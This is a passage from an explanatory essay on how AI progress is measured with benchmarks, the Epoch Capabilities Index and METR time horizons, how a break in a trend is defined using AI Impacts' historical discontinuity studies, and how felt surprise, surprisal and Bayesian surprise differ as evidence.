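# Whose surprise counts as evidence that an AI progress trend has broken

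## How AI progress is measured and who reacts to it

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose, to anyone with a web browser. It astonished many people, partly because few of them had seen anything like it, and many concluded that artificial intelligence (AI) had leapt forward that month. But the model behind it came from GPT-3.5, a series that predated ChatGPT. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, uses a GPT-3.5 result to extend the record back to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The public's surprise could therefore have reflected either a jump in progress or unfamiliarity with earlier progress.

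The March date alone doesn't settle whether the trend broke, since GPT-3.5 might itself have been a leap beyond earlier models. Settling that requires a record of what AI models could do over several years and knowledge of what the astonished people had expected, both of which are harder to get than they sound.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For example, GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for a hard American mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils, and FrontierMath contains problems meant to challenge specialists. In Epoch AI's published data, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME at its high setting and 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

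A benchmark is poor at telling models apart when they score near its top or bottom. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, so later models could gain at most eight points, however much better they were. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models bunch together near the top like this. GPT-4 also scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, where a model half as good would have scored about the same. GPT-5, released 29 months after GPT-4, scored close to the top of that test. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, which is short for judging whether a trend of many years has changed.

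### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets around the ceiling on individual benchmarks by combining them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score computed from 41 benchmarks. Models that have been tested on more than one benchmark show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. GPT-4 did very well on GSM8K and very badly on OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME must be far harder, and a model that does well on it should get a higher score even if it was never tested on GSM8K.

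The formula behind this is compact:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI score), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best reproduce the recorded scores.

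Benchmark scores follow an S-curve as capability rises, which can mislead anyone who follows a single test. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, the expected score is 2% at a capability of 120, 12% at 130, 50% at 140, 88% at 150 and 98% at 160. If capability rose at a constant rate, someone watching only this benchmark would see little change, then a leap, then a plateau. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve will saturate quickly, and by the same arithmetic it will also seem to take off suddenly.

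The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (90% confidence interval 159.3 to 165.8). That interval includes the central estimates of several rival models, so a gap of a point or two between neighbouring models means very little.

It is less clear how much capability an ECI point represents. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, where one more degree is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, and it likens the ECI to an IQ score. The objection seems right. A straight line on an ECI chart shows regular progress in ECI points, but capability in some deeper sense might be speeding up or slowing down. The chart can still serve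 as a basis for prediction, because a forecaster who extends the line and misses has learned that something changed.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The blog emptysqua.re describes one task in METR's collection, speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

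To get the number, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks, where it has no reliable times of that kind, it uses estimates. Then it runs each AI model six times on every task, together with software that lets the model use tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

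$$p(t) = \sigma(a - b\log t)$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p$ the model's chance of success, and $a$ and $b$ the fitted numbers. The chance reaches one half where $\log t = a/b$, and the $t$ that satisfies this is the 50% horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter, since a model is more reliable on easier work.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file lists a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR first published an estimate of about 14.5 hours, but in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting.

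A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model does half of every 12-hour job. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for newcomers with little context, who are more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the code.

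METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and the newest models have reached that range. METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that people have to judge. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

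A time horizon describes tidy tasks with checkable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage far shorter stretches of real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, someone who expects office work to follow the chart will be surprised even if the chart's trend continues.

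### Why the axis is logarithmic

METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen. A quantity that doubles every $d$ months therefore rises by the same distance every $d$ months, which makes a straight line. If $h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, then $\log_2 h(t) = \log_2 h_0 + t/d$, which is a straight line with slope $1/d$. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis because its formula already includes a logarithm, so each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant factor.

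The choice of axis matters a good deal for who is surprised, because the same data can look like an explosion on a linear axis and a continuing trend on a logarithmic one. According to AI Directory, a popular guide, the top models around ChatGPT's launch handled tasks that take people about 30 seconds. On a linear chart one metre tall with 12 hours at the top, 30 seconds sits 0.7 millimetres above the bottom, and the whole history up to 2022 looks flat. On a logarithmic chart of the same height that starts at two seconds, roughly where METR's series begins in 2019, the same point is 27 centimetres up, after nearly four doublings.

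The straight line is a less reliable guide to progress at some task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that it mostly does, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

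The human times are the other weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time therefore deserves more trust than any single horizon, though the news nearly always reports single horizons.

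### The public, researchers and forecasters

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who read METR's line as proof that human-level AI is near, safety campaigners who read it as a warning of catastrophe, and executives who change their companies' strategy because of it. These people disagree about what the line implies, but their surprise at a new point depends on where they expected it to fall. It helps to sort observers into three groups by what they expected.

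"The public" here means people who encounter AI through products and news and don't follow any measure of its progress. Many of them don't have expectations precise enough for a new model to contradict.

Researchers who build or study AI systems know a great deal about how models work, but that is different from knowing where the ECI will stand next June. Many of them have no professional reason to follow such measures.

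Forecasters state in advance what they think will happen, ideally in a dated forecast, which gives a probability or a range and is written down before anyone knows the result. Generalist forecasters have good records on many subjects, from elections to epidemics. The best known are the "superforecasters", the name psychologist Philip Tetlock's research project gave to the most accurate participants in its forecasting tournaments. Trend trackers follow measures of AI progress and base their forecasts on them, as the AI Futures Project does when it revises its published timelines.

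The split matters because the two can be equally surprised for unrelated reasons. Say the line of past horizons, extended to next spring, gives 12 hours. A trend tracker writes down 9 to 16 hours. A generalist, who has learned from hundreds of other questions that the world usually changes less than excited people expect, writes down 3 to 6. If the new model comes in at 12 hours, the generalist is badly surprised and the line is intact. If it comes in at 50, both are surprised, and the tracker's miss is the one that says something about the line. (Both might be wise to wait for METR to check its arithmetic.)

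The labels describe what a person was doing before the result arrived, and a job title is a poor guide to that. In November 2026, METR reported that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about twice as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and blogs as thezvi, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the finding did not surprise him, but that he was surprised how many others it had surprised, including METR's own team. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) He asked them "Were you not paying attention?" in a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*.

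### Bayes' rule

Whether somebody's astonishment should change anyone else's mind is a question about evidence, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to answer it. In its odds form it reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before seeing the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For an AI release, the hypothesis would be that the trend has broken, and the evidence would be that a particular person is surprised.

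Suppose, as a simpler case, that one new restaurant in five is excellent, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A friend raves about the latest one. He raves about 80% of excellent restaurants and 40% of ordinary ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. The posterior odds are 2 to 4, and the chance that the restaurant is excellent rises from 20% to 33%. If the praise came instead from a fussier friend, who raves about 80% of excellent restaurants but only 8% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio would be 10, the odds would be 10 to 4, and the chance would be 71%. Praise from a friend who raves about every restaurant has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

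## What counts as a break in a trend

Bayes' rule needs a hypothesis whose truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels, so a break has to be defined by the data alone. A trend is a measure of progress over time and a curve that fits its past values. Extending the curve to a later date gives an extrapolation, and the trend has broken if the actual value differs from it by more than noise can explain. A break can be a jump, where the level rises once and progress then continues at its old speed, or a change of rate, where the slope is different from then on.

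People who agree on this definition can still disagree about whether a trend has broken, because each must choose a measure, a period of past data and a shape of curve. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology to judge how likely one is in AI, and it tried to make these choices consistently.

### Counting progress in years

AI Impacts began with developments that somebody suspected of being leaps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. For each one the researchers chose a quantity to follow, in this case the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and collected historical records of it. At each new record they estimated how fast the quantity had been growing until then, and calculated how many years that growth would have needed to get from the previous record to the new one. Subtracting the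 years that had really passed gives the size of the departure:

$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, adding those 200 units would have taken 100 years, and only five have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the old trend. For exponential growth, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the measure.

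Choosing $r$ is much of the difficulty. The researchers used the average growth between two past records, so they had to decide how far back to start. If a quantity barely moved from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, it makes sense to judge a 1992 record by the growth rate since 1967. They assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly had some other shape, and they skipped any record with fewer than two before it because it had no trend to depart from.

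AI Impacts counts a departure of at least ten years as a substantial discontinuity and one of at least a hundred as a large one. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the new value lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. That judgement serves as the noise test in the definition above. When records are sparse or erratic, the next value is hard to predict, so a large miss may not mean that the trend has broken.

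*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends, though AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the count as 38. Ten events produced large robust discontinuities, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five events produced robust discontinuities equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 more departed by at least ten years from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities.

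The figures are too high because the researchers were looking for leaps. They asked the public for examples, offered a bounty for them, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

The 1.4% is for leaps worth a century of progress at the old rate, so it isn't a suitable prior probability that a new AI model has broken a trend. METR's time horizon series only goes back to 2019. AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in labelling images in 2012, was a few years ahead of the earlier results in its contest. AI Impacts doesn't count that as a discontinuity, although the trend before it was only two years long. The study is good evidence that enormous leaps are rare, even where people expected to find them, but it provides little evidence about leaps of a few months.

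### A few months ahead

Since September 2024 the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A model 3 points above the trend line is therefore $3/14 = 0.21$ years, or about 2.6 months, ahead.

Whether 2.6 months is a break depends on the noise. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval should contain the next record-setting model nine times in ten. It accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of past models around the trend line. On 9 June 2026 the line was at 162.0 and the interval ran from 158.9 to 166.9, so a model 3 points above the line would have been well inside. To exceed the interval, a model would have had to be almost 5 points above the line, which is more than four months of progress. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, was half a point above the line, or about two weeks ahead.

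Even a score outside the interval can be luck. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026. If the trend held and their misses were independent, the chance that at least one would land outside a 90% interval is $1 - 0.9^{13}$, about 75%. Treating every score outside the interval as a break would therefore produce false alarms.

### Jumps and changes of rate

A jump ahead of a trend doesn't always lead to faster progress. The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures no one built a larger one for forty years. Progress did speed up after the superconductor of 1987, which works at a higher temperature than any before it and which AI Impacts puts 140 years ahead of the trend. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The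 rate of progress can also change with hardly any jump, as it did for land speed records. Progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet no record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

The two kinds of break usually occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, but later data points are stronger evidence that the rate has changed.

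One data point can't distinguish a jump in level from a change in slope. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, the trend puts it at 170 today, and a new model scores 177. The level may have just jumped by 7 points with the slope still at 14, or the slope may have doubled to 28 six months ago. Both fit the new score exactly. In three months the index would reach 180.5 in the first case and 184 in the second, and in a year 191 and 205. With noise of 3 to 5 points either way, it would take about half a year of further releases to tell the two cases apart. A third possibility is that the model is an outlier, like the steamship *Great Eastern*, and the record will stand until the old trend catches up.

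For this reason, AI Impacts adopted a faster trend only at the third point, after two surprising records in a row, rather than after a single discontinuity.

It can take months to tell whether a trend has broken, as it did with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI's trend line for the older kind of model, extrapolated to that date, gave a score of 132.6. The o1-mini model scored 136.6, which was above the line but within its 90% interval. In December the full o1 scored 142.7, against an extrapolation of 134.3. This was clearly outside the noise, since the interval's upper edge was 139.2, and it put o1 about 16 months ahead at the old rate of roughly 6 points a year.

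It could still have been a jump. Carrying the old slope forward from o1 gives about 147 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, a gap too small to settle anything. By December 2025 the same calculation gives 149, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155. So it took about a year after o1 for the change of rate to stand out from the noise. (This is a reading in hindsight. Epoch AI fitted the old line to models released up to February 2025, so nobody could have drawn exactly that line when o1 appeared.)

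METR published a report on Anthropic in November 2026, after 11 weeks inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone for a single step at Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, with the same rate before and after. He thinks the models Anthropic had kept internal rule this out. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that there were three internal models, all better than anything the public had seen, and that the plotted line gets about twice as steep around October 2025.

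Progress can speed up at one company without speeding up across the field. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry trend line in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was just above it in June 2026. Anthropic's public models gained 12.5 points in that time, while the line rose by 7.6. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be catching up, and a straight line still fit the industry as a whole.

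### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A more careful way to look for a change of rate is to let several curves compete. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where $y$ is the score and $t$ the time in years since the first observation:

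| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $y = a + bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one breakpoint | Rate may change at the best-fitting date |
| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Speeds up, very gradually |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Speeds up steadily |
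| Power law | $y = a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Speeds up, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Multiplies by a constant factor |
| Hyperbola | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Reaches infinity at the date $t_0$ |

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a line, because it can bend to follow the noise. Epoch AI therefore tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves each time, until it reached the end of the series. The curve with the smallest root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) ranked best. Epoch AI measured the error for predictions at several distances ahead, but chose six months as its main test in advance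 so that it couldn't pick a distance to suit a result.

Epoch AI also checked that the answer didn't depend on a few models or on how it selected them. Companies now release models more often, and a shorter gap between releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, two of which gave every day the same weight however many models came out. It then removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether the ranking of curves changed. It describes this last check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

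Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so the test found both a jump and a change of rate. On any one measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. If progress followed a hyperbola or a quadratic, there was no break in September 2024, because the curve already included faster progress. The test is much better evidence that progress accelerated than that it accelerated abruptly.

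It doesn't identify the cause either. Around the same months, companies were also giving models more computing power while they answered and using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single line predicted it best. Models there get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change. The acceleration on the other three may be narrower than it looks, since they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Naam's complaint about real work is consistent with this. Naam says that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew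 far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

### How the window and the curve decide the verdict

Time horizons show how much depends on where the past begins. METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting years when it replaced its old set of 170 tasks with a new one of 228:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
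|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR didn't test models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the first row reuses their old results.)

The choice of growth rate can determine whether a new model looks like a breakthrough, business as usual or a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Six months of growth from there gives about 10 hours at the rate since 2019, 14 hours at the rate since 2023 and 22 hours at the rate since 2024. A model released on that date with a horizon of 14 hours would be three months ahead of the first trend, on the second and two months behind the third.

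The table also shows that changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The models were mostly the same, but GPT-4's estimates went down and GPT-5's went up by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In a later METR data file, which Poleg charts, the doubling time is about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. All this is compatible with ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust, since he varied the human completion times and not the starting year. He couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

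No rule settles which window is right. A long window averages over a real change of rate, so new models keep appearing ahead of trend for years after the change. A short window adapts quickly but rests on few models, and may cover an unusually fast or slow spell. METR raised this last problem about its own work at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR compared the recent rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, allowed that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would exaggerate the later departure from trend.

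The shape of the curve can matter even more than the window. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the British Royal Navy's largest warships. Against a linear or exponential trend, the ship was around 400 years ahead. But the warships' sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

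Both numbers are valid, but the smaller one needs careful interpretation. The hyperbola reached infinity about a dozen years after the ship, so even an infinitely large ship would have been only about a dozen years early. A discontinuity measured in years can't be large on a curve like that. Likewise, someone who fits a hyperbola to the ECI or to time horizons will seldom find a new model far ahead of trend, because the curve soon reaches almost any value. METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison covered models only up to March 2025, before most of the data from reasoning models existed.

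### Breaks with and without surprise

Under this definition, whether an event broke a trend is separate from whether it surprised people, and the historical cases include every combination of the two. Grace didn't survey people about how surprised they were, so the columns below are based on how famous an event became and whether earlier data pointed to it.

| | Surprising or celebrated | Foreseeable from the data |
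|---|---|---|
| **Break** | Nuclear weapons | Intercontinental missiles |
| **No break found** | Penicillin, on syphilis trends | Chess programs |

Nuclear weapons broke the trend in explosive power, however one reasonably draws the curve. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful, a jump that AI Impacts puts at roughly 7,000 years of progress. They relied on nuclear fission, which physicists had only recently discovered, so no one could have predicted them from the record of chemical explosives.

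The intercontinental ballistic missile was also a break, putting the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of the previous trend. The Soviet Union's first successful test, in August 1957, cut the time between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. This surprised people who had been watching only the transatlantic record, but someone who followed rockets could have predicted it. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. Rocket speeds had been rising more quickly than aircraft speeds, and rockets were bound to far exceed the transatlantic speed record as soon as they had the range to cross.

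AI Impacts expected penicillin, a famous drug, to show up in the figures for syphilis, but found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and for patients who completed treatment, it doesn't appear to have been much more effective than the previous drug. Its great advantage was that the treatment was far less terrible. AI Impacts didn't find good figures for that, so there may have been a break that nobody measured. Grace's impression from all the cases is that fame and discontinuity are loosely connected.

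A Swedish computer chess association has rated chess programs since 1984. Up to 2018, the ratings never jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend. They rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph.

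## Three things that are called surprise

Sorting the historical breaks by how surprising they were required using fame as a stand-in, partly because "surprise" has no single meaning. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) analyses 18 mathematical definitions from research on how brains handle unexpected events. For AI trends, three notions are enough: a feeling of astonishment, how improbable an event was under a forecast that someone already held, and how much beliefs change as a result. These often occur together, so it is easy to take one as proof of another.

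### The feeling

*A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* describes a model of the emotion of surprise in which people unconsciously compare new information with whatever belief is active in their mind, and feel surprised when the gap is large enough. The paper conjectures that people react less to gradual change because each step leaves only a small gap. If so, someone who tries every new AI model will seldom feel surprised, while someone who tries one model in 2022 and the next in 2025 probably will, though both are watching the same trend.

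Some of what people call surprise at AI is novelty. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, point out that something is novel to a person who has never encountered it before, whereas surprise requires an expectation that turned out wrong. ChatGPT was novel to many of the people it amazed in 2022.

### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how improbable an event was under a forecast that someone held before it happened. If the forecast gave the event a probability $p$, its surprisal in bits is

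$$S = -\log_2 p$$

An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits, and one with a probability of one hundredth has 6.6 bits. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* calls this measure Shannon surprisal, after Claude Shannon, who founded information theory.

The same result can have very different surprisals for different people. A trend tracker expected the new model's 12-hour time horizon, but a generalist forecaster didn't. If the tracker gave a 40% probability to a horizon between 10 and 14 hours and the generalist gave it 10%, the surprisal is 1.3 bits for the tracker and 3.3 bits for the generalist.

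Surprisal also depends on how finely one describes the result. Under the same model, a horizon between 11.9 and 12.1 hours is much less probable than one between 10 and 14 hours, so it has a higher surprisal. The number means little unless the forecaster fixes the categories in advance.

### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure how far an event changes someone's beliefs. They compare the probabilities a person gives to a set of hypotheses before and after the event, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

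$$\text{Bayesian surprise} = \sum_M P(M|D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M|D)}{P(M)}$$

Here $M$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the new data, $P(M)$ is the prior probability and $P(M|D)$ is the posterior. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". A hypothesis whose probability doubles contributes one wow, before weighting by its posterior probability.

Suppose an analyst gives a 90% probability that a trend still holds and 10% that it has broken upwards. She has a 90% prediction interval for the next record score, so if the trend holds, there is a 5% chance of a score above the interval. If the trend has broken, she puts that chance at 50%. The next model then lands above the interval. The overall probability of this was

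$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.095$$

which gives a surprisal of 3.4 bits. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a break rises to $0.05/0.095$, or 53%, and the Bayesian surprise is

$$0.526\,\log_2\frac{0.526}{0.1} + 0.474\,\log_2\frac{0.474}{0.9} = 1.26 - 0.44 = 0.82 \text{ wows}$$

(Modirshanechi and colleagues put the two distributions the other way round, as does Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*. That gives 0.59 here. The order changes the size of the answer but never whether it is zero.)

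The table compares this event with two others that the analyst might have seen.

| Event | Chance if trend holds | Chance if trend broke | Surprisal | Probability of a break afterwards | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the interval | 5% | 50% | 3.4 bits | 53% | 0.82 wows |
| Score inside the interval | 90% | 50% | 0.2 bits | 6% | 0.02 wows |
| Last digit of the score is 7 | 10% | 10% | 3.3 bits | 10% | 0 |

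A last digit of 7 is about as improbable as a score above the interval, and it tells the analyst nothing. Bayes' rule makes it possible to see why. Since $P(M|D)/P(M)$ equals $P(D|M)/P(D)$, the formula for Bayesian surprise can take another form:

$$-\log_2 P(D) \;-\; \sum_M P(M|D)\,\bigl[-\log_2 P(D|M)\bigr]$$

The term on the left is the surprisal, and the sum on the right is the average surprisal that would remain if the analyst knew which hypothesis was true. For the high score, the Bayesian surprise is $3.4 - 2.6 = 0.8$. For the last digit it is $3.3 - 3.3 = 0$, because knowing whether the trend had broken wouldn't have helped her predict the digit. Bayesian surprise can therefore never be larger than surprisal, but surprisal can be very large when Bayesian surprise is zero.

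Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can move in opposite directions. Suppose the analyst had thought a broken trend would produce a score above the interval 90% of the time instead of 50%. The high score would have been more probable overall, so its surprisal would fall from 3.4 bits to 2.9. But it would also be stronger evidence of a break, so the Bayesian surprise would rise from 0.82 to 1.35 wows.

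### Random strings, snow and clouds

*Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) gives a cleaner case. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and gets 100100010011010011011111111100. The chance of exactly that string is about one in a billion, a surprisal of 30 bits, yet seeing it changes nobody's mind. Thirty zeros in a row is just as improbable for a fair coin, but it would make anyone suspect the coin, because a coin that always lands tails produces thirty zeros every time. Even an observer who had given such a coin only a one-in-a-million chance would now be 99.9% sure of it. No comparable rival hypothesis predicts the messy string.

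Many AI results are improbable in ways that have little to do with the trend. For example, any forecast would give a very low probability to the exact set of METR's 228 tasks that a model completes.

Baldi's example is the "white snow" of an untuned television. The snow is surprising at first because the viewer was expecting a programme, and it might mean a storm or a toddler with the remote control. A few seconds later the viewer expects random dots, so each new frame has no Bayesian surprise, although it still carries megabytes of Shannon's information.

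Maguire and colleagues identify a gap in Bayesian surprise too. The calculation needs a list of hypotheses, and nobody has "a brick will come through the window" on the list until it happens. It also doesn't explain why a cloud shaped like a dog catches the eye, since most people decide the shape is a fluke and don't change their beliefs. Maguire and colleagues argue that people are detecting a pattern where their model implies only noise, which is useful because it can prompt them to look for a hypothesis they had left out.

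A pattern in the misses can be evidence that a trend has broken. If the trend line is right and each new record is equally likely to fall above or below it, six records in a row above the line have a 1 in 64 chance, the same as any other exact sequence of six. But a steeper trend would produce that sequence and few of the others, so the run is evidence of a steeper trend. A single high score could easily be a coincidence.

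### Head and gut

In an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes being astonished by progress he had expected. He had followed AI for years, knew about scaling laws (the regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs), and thought language models would improve fast. He had no theory on which progress would stall. Yet when he first played with the newest models, part of him reacted with "oh, actually" and "real deal". He distinguishes his head, the beliefs he would state if asked, from his gut, his sense of what is real, and mainly his gut was surprised.

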